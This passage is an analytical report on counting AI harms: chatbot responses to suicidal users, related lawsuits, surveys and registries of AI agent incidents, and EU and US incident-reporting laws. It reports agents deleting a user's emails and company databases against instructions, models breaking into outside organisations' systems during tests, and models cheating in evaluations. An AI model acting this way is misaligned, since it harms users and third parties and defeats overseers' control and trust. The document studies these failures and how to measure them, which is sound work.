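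The calculation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers estimated harm by multiplying exposure by a failure rate. If they overestimated the number of American users, both totals would be too high and the error would cancel out in the ratio. If the failure rates are correct, drawing the two independently therefore makes the fall in harm per conversation look less certain than it should.

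The failure rates may be wrong, though, and the weights are sensitive to them. Using the clinicians' smaller improvement instead of the original rates, the same calculation would put nearly 80% of the weight on "unclassifiable". On current evidence, chatbots probably handled these conversations better by the end of 2025, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

The method's results look more certain when the records are better. For driverless cars, Mengesha and colleagues use the mandatory crash reports and give "mitigating" a weight of 91%, because reports fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles between 2024 and 2025. Some of that fall may be due to the reporting rules, which were narrowed in June 2025.

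### Why rare conversations are hard to count

OpenAI has to use software to find conversations about suicide among hundreds of millions of others, so even a detector with high specificity raises many false alarms.

Suppose 0.15% of a million users talk about suicidal plans, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity:

| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about suicidal plans | 1,500 | 1,350 |
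| Do not | 998,500 | 9,985 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 11,335 |

Only 12% of the flags are correct (1,350 out of 11,335). A company that reported the flagged share without correcting it would say 1.13% of its users were at risk, more than seven times the true figure.

Epidemiologists correct for such errors with the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

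In this example, the formula gives the right answer:

(0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0015, or 0.15%

But the company has to know the specificity almost exactly. Suppose it believes the specificity is 99% when it is really 98.9%. The detector will mistakenly flag about 1,000 more users than the company expects, and the flagged share will be 1.233%. With 99% in the formula, the company's corrected estimate will be 0.26%, although the true figure has not changed. If the specificity is really 99.1%, the estimate will be 0.04%. Errors of a tenth of a percentage point in opposite directions can therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of about seven.

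To measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, the company would have to check about 38,000 harmless conversations by hand. It could instead check a sample of the flagged users to estimate how many flags were false alarms. That would not show how many people the detector missed, because they are among the 99% of users it did not flag.

OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives and that small differences in measurement can greatly change the numbers. It does not give its detector's sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders cannot correct the 0.15% figure or put a range around it.

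The result of an independent study also depended on how it defined mental health use. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) describes how McBain and colleagues used a language model to classify 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. They found that 0.21% were about mental health if they counted only real people seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90%, about 23 times as many, if they counted any mental health content.

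McBain and colleagues checked their classifier against 370 conversations that people had coded, and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. At that specificity, the classifier would wrongly flag 5% of irrelevant conversations, but under the broad definition it flagged only 4.90% of the whole collection. Using the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct for these error rates would therefore give a prevalence slightly below zero. The classifier presumably did better on the full collection than on the 370, but the sample is too small to show how much better. The study also covers only conversations that users chose to make public, and people may be less willing to share one about suicide.

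### Newer tests, but no newer prevalence figure

News reports still rely on OpenAI's 2025 figure of 0.15%. Outlook India cites a calculation by the broadcaster NPR that more than 1.35 million people a week discuss suicidal thoughts or intentions with ChatGPT. NPR multiplied OpenAI's percentage by a newer estimate of 900 million users, so the total is higher because ChatGPT has more users, not because of a new measurement of how common these conversations are.

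OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long, difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, but does not give the scores before and after. If this is a relative improvement, the score could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, but it could not have started above 67%. The older system would then have failed at least a third of these cases, though this is little evidence of how it performed in ordinary use.

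Anthropic gives actual scores for its own models, though no figure for how often users bring up suicide. The failure rates depend heavily on the kind of test:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A single message that shows clear risk | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| A longer conversation | 44% | 14% |
| Continuing a real conversation in which an older model may have responded badly | 64% | 9% |

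The newer model did better on all three tests, but its failure rate fell by half on one and by 86% on another. Someone who applied these results to real conversations, as Mengesha and colleagues did with OpenAI's, could get very different estimates of the number of failures depending on which test they chose.

The best independent evidence of improvement comes from Transluce, a non-profit. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the group simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The newer models were far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

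Transluce also found that a model increasingly gives helpful and harmful content in the same response, such as recommending a crisis line and then writing the note. A grader who only checks whether the model discouraged suicide might pass this response, while one who looks at the note would fail it. Simulations can compare models fairly because every model faces the same situations, but they do not show how often those situations occur.

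### Lawsuits over deaths

Wrongful death suits concern a much more serious outcome than a bad response, but they cover far fewer cases. News reports up to November 2026 describe suits involving at least nine chatbot users who died by suicide. These suits make allegations that a court would have to test.

- Business Standard describes the cases of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT.
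- Castanet's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions* covers a group of suits from November 2025 on behalf of seven ChatGPT users, four of whom had died by suicide.
- Outlook India reports a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed it to proceed, which is not a finding that the allegations are true.
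- Babel's *Матір загиблої дівчини подала до суду на OpenAI* reports a suit by the mother of Alice Carrier, who died at the age of 19.
- LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a suit by the parents of a boy who died in April 2026.

Some suits against OpenAI don't belong in a count of self-harm. Two of the suits in IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) allege psychosis. Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her epilepsy medication, and she died from complications of epilepsy. Habib's case concerns suicide, but if he was using ChatGPT in Lebanon, it would fall outside Mengesha and colleagues' question, which covers only American users.

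The suits also come months after the deaths. Reports of the Habib suit appeared about six months after his death, Wan's parents sued about eight months after hers, and the Carrier suit came at least ten months after the death. A count made at the end of 2026 will therefore miss many of the suits over that year's deaths.

Some cases will never produce a ruling on what caused a death. Mengesha and colleagues cite a CNN report that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle suits over teenagers' suicides and mental health. Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, they allege that it misled consumers about safety and broke consumer protection laws. The states might win without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

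### A bad response and a death it caused

A transcript can prove that a chatbot responded badly, but it is much harder to prove that the user would have lived if the chatbot had responded well. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death and, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, has argued that his misuse of the product at least partly caused any harm.

Many people who discuss suicide with a chatbot are already at high risk, so some will die after a bad response that made no difference. Suppose, using invented figures, that a million people discuss suicide with a chatbot in a year, and that 1 in 1,000 would die by suicide if the chatbot always responded well. Suppose also that a third of the million get a bad response, which raises their risk by 20%. About 400 people would then die by suicide after a bad response, but 333 of them would have died anyway. The bad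 responses would have caused the other 67 deaths, about one in six of the total.

If a court had only these averages, it would have to reject all 400 claims, because the chance that the chatbot caused any particular death is 17%, well below the "more likely than not" standard. The number of confirmed failures would be zero even though 67 people had died because of the chatbot. Some families may have stronger evidence, such as messages in which the user was having second thoughts until the chatbot replied, so the claims that succeed would be those with the clearest transcripts.

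Good responses may also prevent deaths, but no lawsuit or incident database would record these prevented deaths. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a full analysis should subtract the harm that AI helps people avoid. A trial could measure the overall effect by giving randomly chosen users different models and comparing what happens to them. OpenAI already compares models in live use, but it says bad responses in sensitive conversations are so rare, and the trials so small, that even its estimates of those responses have wide margins of error. Deaths would be rarer still, and OpenAI would often have no way of learning about them.

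## AI agents that act outside their instructions

An AI agent can cause harm directly by using software tools, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only if somebody acts on it. In one widely shared case from early 2026, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while the user repeatedly told it to stop.

Records of this behaviour come from users' screenshots, mostly from software developers at work; from a registry compiled by security researchers, which draws heavily on security research; and from disclosures by AI developers and a government institute, the best known of which concern tests.

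### Screenshots on X

For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched X for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) in London, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) funded the project. Their count covers "scheming-related" behaviour, which can be misaligned without being covert, so it can include an agent that openly deletes files against its user's wishes.

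They collected posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, told to keep any doubtful posts, removed the clearly irrelevant ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post and its screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search, October 2025 to March 2026 | 3,391,950 |
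| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

A score of 5 means a screenshot or transcript clearly shows misaligned or covert behaviour, and an ordinary mistake is a less likely explanation. But the evidence can be partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored exactly 5. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a threshold of 7 only 30.

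According to the scoring instructions, incidents that score 7 to 9 should reliably indicate trends when added up over time. But the published trend uses every incident that scored at least 5, presumably because 30 incidents in that range over five months are too few to show a trend.

Most of the 698 cases are incident reports, because nobody outside the conversation confirmed them. Users can fake screenshots or leave out the instruction that caused the behaviour, and the model assessed plausibility from the post alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues researched the background of some cases, mainly high-scoring ones, and suggest contacting the people who posted if more certainty is needed.

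### How accurate the scores are

Two experts and nine language models rated the same 52 posts to check the scoring. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against the experts' combined rating, so the researchers chose it.

This does not show that the model is better than an expert. Averaging two people's ratings removes some of their individual errors, so the average is easier to match than either person's ratings alone. The model was also chosen as the best of nine on the same posts used to report its performance.

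The sample was also too small to measure the false positive rate, which matters because only about 1 in 205 screened posts qualifies. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to 1 in every 1,000 of the 183,420 posts, about 180 of the 895 qualifying posts would be false positives. Even if the model scored all 52 harmless posts in the sample correctly, its error rate could still be 5%, which is fifty times higher. Experts could measure precision more directly by reading a random sample of the 698 incidents.

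The study correctly merged 112 posts about the deleted emails, the most famous case, into one incident. It handled duplicates less well for Replit, a coding platform, where five posts became five incidents. The paper's appendix describes one of these as a later report of a database deletion already on the list, another as a follow-up about a wiped codebase, and a third as a round-up of several companies' failures. The database deletion appears to be the one that *The Agent Incident Registry* dates to July 2025, three months before the study began. If so, the study counted one event twice, in October and December, and both dates were wrong. A few such errors hardly change a total of 698, but they show that the monthly figures reflect when posts appeared, not necessarily when incidents happened.

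### What could explain a fivefold rise

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase that chance cannot plausibly explain. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare this increase with two measures of how much people were talking about the subject. Posts that passed the first screening increased by a factor of 1.7, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction increased by a factor of 1.3.

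False positives are also unlikely to explain the increase. If the model's error rate stayed constant, false incidents would have grown only as fast as the number of screened posts, which rose 1.7-fold. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 31 false incidents in the first month and 53 in the last. Genuine incidents would then have risen from 34 to 266, a steeper increase than in the total.

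Growth in agent use is harder to rule out as an explanation. If people became 1.7 times as likely to post about an agent's misbehaviour, in line with the growth in general discussion, the remaining increase is a factor of 4.9 ÷ 1.7, or about 2.9. That would be fully explained if people gave agents nearly three times as much work in February and March as in October and November, even if no agent became more likely to misbehave.

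The study has no figures for agent use, but several popular products came out during those months. One was OpenClaw, free software for running a personal agent, which appeared in November 2025. Hardly anyone had it in October, so it could not have contributed much to the first month's 65 incidents. OpenClaw was the agent in the email case and in the study's highest-scoring incident, in which it published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code.

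Posting habits may also have changed in ways that the 1.7 figure does not account for. Posts with clear evidence score higher, and a user whose coding agent deleted a folder can post a log of its commands. If users learned to include such logs, more posts would reach a score of 5 even if the number of complaints stayed the same. After a famous case, people may also be more likely to recognise similar behaviour and think it worth posting.

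In the statistical model used by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, incidents grew by about 47% a month before adjusting for discussion of AI on X. After the adjustment, the published coefficient implies growth of about 27% a month, or a roughly 2.6-fold increase over the four months between the midpoints of the first and last periods. The adjustment does not account for the number of tasks agents performed. The researchers accept that their method cannot reliably track changes in agents' inclination to scheme, and they list wider use, more capable models and different reporting habits among the possible causes of the rise.

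### The count after March

CLTR has continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory. The later figures in this table come from Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a news report on the observatory's August update:

| Period | Incidents | Incidents a day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
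| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The daily rate of incidents in July was about the same as in February and March, and slightly below the earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March, though news reports focused on July's figure being almost twice June's. The rate reached a record in the 30 days to 7 August, about 8% above the March peak. If incidents had kept growing by 47% a month, there would have been nearly 2,000 in July.

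It seems unlikely that the fall between March and June happened because people used agents half as much. Developers may have fixed some common faults, or users may have become less surprised by them and stopped posting. The July increase also has more than one possible cause. News about agents attacking real companies appeared from the middle of the month and probably made people more alert. Daily figures would help test this, because a jump just after the news broke would suggest that publicity contributed, while a steady rise from the start of July would not.

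The July figure then appeared in another database. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), a single entry in the news-based monitor described in an earlier section, summarises coverage of the observatory's 300 or more cases. The same events therefore count as about 300 in the observatory's database and as one in the monitor.

### Who posts, and whether agents scheme

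Most of the cases in 2026 came from software developers who used AI at work, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). Developers can read an agent's logs, and many use X. Employees with confidentiality agreements may be unable to post about incidents, and an office worker whose agent invents a figure may never find out.

People other than the user are less able to detect and report harm from an agent. Eastern Eye describes an OpenClaw agent that removed a gym member from the waiting list for a class in Australia so that its user could have the place. That member had no transcript and probably no reason to suspect an AI, so this kind of harm becomes public only if the person who benefited reports it.

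Critics also object to the word "scheming". The technology site Sify argues that no AI is scheming, cheating or lying, and that people should watch the companies instead. Shaffer Shane and colleagues partly agree. The most serious harms in their collection include the deletion of two and a half years of student submissions and a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. They say that poor understanding of instructions could explain such cases better than a hidden goal would.

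The agent's motive does not matter much for counting harm, since the students' work disappeared either way, but it matters more for forecasting. If the cause is poor understanding, better models should make fewer of these mistakes, but if it is a hidden goal, more capable models might pursue it more effectively. The total of 698 includes both kinds of case without separating them.

### A registry dominated by security research

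*The Agent Incident Registry* requires each entry to have a source that the researchers could retrieve and a supporting quotation. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and had 487 records after merging duplicates. The latest records are from early September 2026.

The registry separates realized harm from demonstrations that harm is possible. Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realized harm, such as the data loss when Replit's agent deleted the database. By contrast, researchers showed that Microsoft's Copilot assistant could leak confidential information but documented no harm to a customer.

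That percentage depends almost entirely on how each event became public:

| How the event became public | Records | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported by a researcher or company | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The share of records that involve realized harm depends on what gets published and which sources are included, so it does not measure the chance that an agent will hurt somebody. Another 100 demonstrations from security researchers would lower the share from 38% to about 31% without making anyone safer. In the main analysis, which covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, the share is 24% (81 records). One security researcher's website supplies 75 of the 336, none with realized harm, and excluding it raises the share to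 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources leaves 166 records, of which 67 (40%) involve realized harm.

The researchers work for a company that sells security products for AI agents, and they declare this conflict of interest. It could have influenced which events they looked for and how they classified them, though they do not use the registry to argue that agents are dangerous. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so the check could catch mistakes but could not show whether two people working independently would agree.

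### Why 54% is not the risk of autonomy

Among the 336 records, realized harm occurred in 8% of those about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. It would be easy to conclude that full autonomy makes harm almost seven times as likely. The registry's detailed figures point to a different explanation:

| Records with realized harm | Assistants | Systems that need approval | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
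|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in real use and failures with no attacker | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |
| Vulnerability reports and research demonstrations | 1 of 76 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 117 | 2 of 26 |
| All records | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Assistants and fully autonomous systems have fairly similar rates of realized harm within each type of source. Among real attacks and failures, 86% of the assistants' records involve realized harm, compared with 91% for fully autonomous systems. Among vulnerability reports and demonstrations, almost no records in either group do. The overall rates differ because 92% of the assistants' records come from security research, compared with 44% for fully autonomous systems.

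The researchers also adjusted the full catalogue of 487 records to give every group the same mix of sources. The adjusted shares were 42% for assistants, 41% for systems that need approval, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones. Systems that need approval have so few records of real attacks and failures that their figure means little.

The adjustment does not show that autonomy is harmless either. The registry contains only published events, so it omits the millions of tasks in which nothing went wrong. An autonomous system could cause ten times as many harmful events per task as an assistant and still have the same share of realized harm among its published events.

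The autonomy labels cause a further problem because they describe how independently the system acted during the event. If an agent that normally asks for approval deletes a database without asking, it can be labelled as more autonomous than it normally is. To estimate the effect of autonomy, researchers would need to classify systems before anything went wrong, follow them through similar tasks and count the harms.

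The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. The researchers compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. Every InjecAgent case begins with an attacker's instruction, whereas 92 of the registry's records describe incidents with no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. A company that relied on InjecAgent alone would never test for a failure like Replit's. The comparison is valid even if the registry misses most failures.

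### When developers found out

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Fowler's *Fragments* (2026), the publicity prompted Anthropic to check what its own models had been doing, and it found three cases in which they had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' data. The European Union's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, says the access extended to production systems, which organisations use for their real work.

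| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs among OpenAI's agents | Weeks before the Hugging Face attack | At the time | Late August |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Late July | 30 July |

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) gives the dates of the Hugging Face attack and of OpenAI's discovery. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) gives the start and disclosure dates for the Anthropic cases. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, describes the warning signs.

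The three lags have different causes. OpenAI employees had seen the warning signs, but outsiders didn't learn of them until somebody disclosed them. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed first. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* recounts that it disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed its cases within days of finding them, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic's cases are the only ones in the table that came to light because a developer reviewed old activity.

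These lags can reverse the apparent order of events. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, writes that the trend started in July with OpenAI and that Anthropic and then Meta followed with announcements. That is the order in which the companies disclosed their cases, but at least one of Anthropic's cases happened before the attack on Hugging Face. A chart of disclosures would show agents suddenly breaking out in July, though the behaviour had begun by April at the latest. The July cluster partly reflects one company's decision to look for such cases.

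About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Știrile ProTV. *The Agent Incident Registry* keeps one record per campaign, so it would count this attack the same as one agent deleting one database.

### Real victims of a test

The attacks on Hugging Face and on the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure happened during tests. In August, AISI found a third case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a hacking campaign against real people during a cybersecurity test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* groups the three cases because the models acted against real systems without specific authorisation.

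Whether these cases belong in a count depends on the count's purpose. The LessWrong post *we should start looking for scheming in the wild* defines "in the wild" as any setting that nobody created to measure something. All three cases fall outside that definition because they arose in settings created for measurement. Hugging Face still suffered a real attack, so a count of organisations harmed by AI should include that case. A company deciding whether to let an agent manage its invoices would learn less from the attack, because a cybersecurity test, unlike invoicing, asks a model to attack something.

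The posts on X cover wider use, which these disclosures leave out. Tommy Shaffer Shane told the Guardian that people sometimes think such behaviour appears only in tests, but that the observatory sees similar behaviour in wider use. The posts support his claim that it happens there. They are less informative about its severity, since most of the harms in the original study were minor or easy to reverse, and none resembled hundreds of agents attacking a company.

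Like the researchers who tested legal AI tools, an institute that runs its own tests, such as AISI, knows how many attempts it made and can calculate a rate. Suppose it gives two models the same task 100 times each, and one oversteps its instructions in 6 runs and the other in 2. The measured rates are 6% and 2%, and they don't depend on users noticing the behaviour and posting about it. But with only 100 runs each, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 12% for the first model and from under 1% to 7% for the second, so the ranking would be uncertain. If 1,000 runs each gave the same percentages, the ranking would be fairly secure.

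Such a rate applies only to the task in the test, as with OpenAI's deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm. A 6% rate when the task is to break into a simulated network is little help in estimating how often an agent would overstep while updating a spreadsheet.

### The penalty for looking

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows how much a list of failures depends on which companies publish theirs. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, used an AI agent to search public documents for incidents and included 24 of them in the list. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, and 3 from a post by OpenAI.

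METR's list includes seven times as many incidents involving Anthropic's agents as OpenAI's, and none involving those of Google, Meta or xAI. This is more likely to be because Anthropic describes such behaviour in more detail than because its agents misbehave more often. METR cannot rule out cases that developers missed or chose not to publish. The counts also depend on which incidents METR selects. In its own evaluations, it found more than 100 solutions in which models had cheated, but it included only the 18 incidents it considered most interesting after a quick review.

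Anthropic's search in July shows the same effect within one company. The search added three intrusions to the company's public record without making its models more dangerous. It probably made them safer, because a company can fix only the problems it knows about. If a rival had ten undiscovered intrusions, none of them would have appeared on its public record.

It is less clear whether looking worse in a count of disclosures harms a developer. Fowler concluded from the OpenAI and Anthropic cases that model builders in general lack sufficient controls, and Newport treated Anthropic's announcement as a sign that OpenAI's case was not a one-off. Both reactions are reasonable, but a company that had not searched for failures would have avoided this kind of coverage. But Hugging Face's disclosure shows that staying silent is risky when the victim can disclose the incident first. Searching probably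 hurts a developer most when it finds failures that no outsider would ever notice.

Developers could reduce the penalty by publishing how thoroughly they searched. Three intrusions in 3,000 test runs would be alarming, while three in 3 million would suggest a rare fault. Readers would also need to know what period the search covered, what it could detect and whether anyone checked a sample of the runs it cleared. If several companies published the same information, readers could tell whether a company reporting zero intrusions had searched and found none or had not looked.

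Without that information, even a fall in disclosures would be hard to interpret. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that developers moved quickly to contain their agents after the summer, but the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the agents can do. If she is right, developers could report fewer incidents in 2027 either because containment works or because more capable agents are harder to detect.

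## Reports that the law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves what to tell the public about their agents' attacks. The European Union (EU) and California now require developers to report some serious AI incidents to the authorities, and New York will from January 2027. The number of official reports will depend heavily on how each law defines an incident, as it does for NHTSA's crash order and the FDA's device reports.

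The number of places with such laws depends on what counts as incident reporting. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count four as of November 2025: the EU, California, China and South Korea. Mengesha and colleagues found only the EU, California and New York in May 2026. China requires companies that offer generative AI to report "illegal content" to the government, which is incident reporting only if forbidden speech counts as a harm.

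### Who must report, and what

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that score loan applicants. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. Both duties concern a "serious incident". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the definition, under which an AI system must directly or indirectly lead to one of these outcomes:

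- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's law, SB 53, uses the term "critical safety incident" and covers only developers of frontier models. It lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes to them or theft of them, resulting in death or injury
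- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit it

Only the last kind can be reportable before anyone is hurt. An earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set its own threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopts California's definition.

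| | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours |
| Start | August 2026 on paper, but December 2027 or August 2028 in practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
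| What the public sees | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | No duty to publish reports |

The European Commission's *Article 73* gives providers two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for most other incidents. They can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Article 55 sets no number of days, but a voluntary code of practice for developers does. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists similar limits, plus five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the problem is resolved.

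These deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of its models' intrusions, and a reporting deadline would not have started during that time. The EU requires providers to monitor their products after release but, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, does not specify how they should analyse what they find. A company that looks less carefully could therefore file fewer reports without missing a deadline.

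Official totals will also be hard for outsiders to check. National authorities must pass every Article 73 report to the European Commission, and Article 55 reports go to its AI Office, so the Commission should eventually receive both sets. It does not have to combine them or publish the result. California's summary will be public, but its totals will be anonymised, so readers will not be able to tell whether ten reports came from one developer or five.

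### A duty with nothing to report

Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But an amending law that came into force a few days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

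The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73 itself. But if no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, the article seems to cover no systems until then. An official count of zero for 2027 would therefore not show how safe these systems were.

The count will probably start low after that too, because the Act exempts most systems already in use unless their designs change significantly. For example, the reporting duty would cover a credit model that goes on sale in January 2028, but not an identical one that went on sale in November 2027 and never changed significantly.

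Suppose, using invented figures, that credit models cause 100 reportable incidents every year, and that companies replace or redesign a fifth of the models each year at a steady pace. About 10 of the incidents would involve covered models in the first year, 30 in the second and 50 in the third, so reports would rise fivefold while harm stayed the same. Another jump could come around August 2030, when older systems intended for public authorities must comply.

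Some AI harms will never appear in the Article 73 count because another law already covers them. For medical devices, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If a faulty diagnostic program kills a patient, the report belongs in the medical device system, so anyone counting AI-related deaths in Europe will have to combine reports from both systems.

The Commission was supposed to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, and issued a draft that September. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised this. The interpretation of "serious" alone could greatly change how many incidents are reported.

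### Five events, four verdicts

The OECD's definition is broader than those in the laws. It covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human, labour or intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The harm to health or property does not have to be serious.

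This table applies the definitions to five events similar to those discussed in earlier sections. No regulator or court has ruled on most of these questions, so the answers are interpretations of the texts.

| Event | OECD | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A suicide after conversations with a chatbot | Yes, if the chatbot contributed | No | Yes, if there is reasonable suspicion that the chatbot contributed | No |
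| A lawyer's filing with an invented citation | Unclear | No | Probably not | No |
| A coding agent that deletes a company's database | Yes | Usually not | Unclear | No |
| An agent that enters an outside company's systems during a test | Yes, if it did harm | No | Disputed | Probably not |
| A credit model that discriminates | Yes | Yes, for newer systems from December 2027 | Only if such a model caused it | No |

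The OECD's definition covers up to five of these events, Article 73 covers one, and the state laws probably cover none. Mengesha and colleagues complain that the EU's definition leaves out many harms that are serious in the ordinary sense of the word. The state laws leave out far more because they are meant to catch catastrophes. A regulator could take a low count in California as a good sign about catastrophes but could learn almost nothing from it about everyday harm.

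The suicide shows how the standard of proof affects the count. Under the code for general-purpose models, reasonable suspicion that the model caused a death is enough for a report. In the invented example in the section on self-harm, a developer that reported all 400 deaths that followed a bad response would be correct in 67 cases, while a court might confirm none.

The invented citation may fall outside every definition. A court fine for the lawyer is not obviously harm to property, though a client who loses a case because of the citation might have a stronger claim. The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is intended to help judges research the law, but not if it is intended for lawyers. A judge's tool that invented a case could therefore cause a reportable incident if it led to a breach of someone's right to a fair trial.

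For the deleted database, it is unclear whether lost data counts as property and how much must be lost for the harm to be serious. Freshfields, another law firm, says the Commission's draft guidance refers to the purchase price when it discusses damage to property. A company's own records have no purchase price, even if losing them would put the company out of business.

The discriminatory credit model is the best fit for Article 73. News-based databases are likely to miss this kind of harm, and a legal duty to report could expose it without a journalist or a lawsuit. But the provider must first discover the pattern, which it can do only by comparing decisions across many applicants.

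### The dispute over OpenAI's report

OpenAI has already filed a serious incident report in the EU. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, says the AI Act may not have required it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, believes the attack on Hugging Face was reportable but future incidents may not be.

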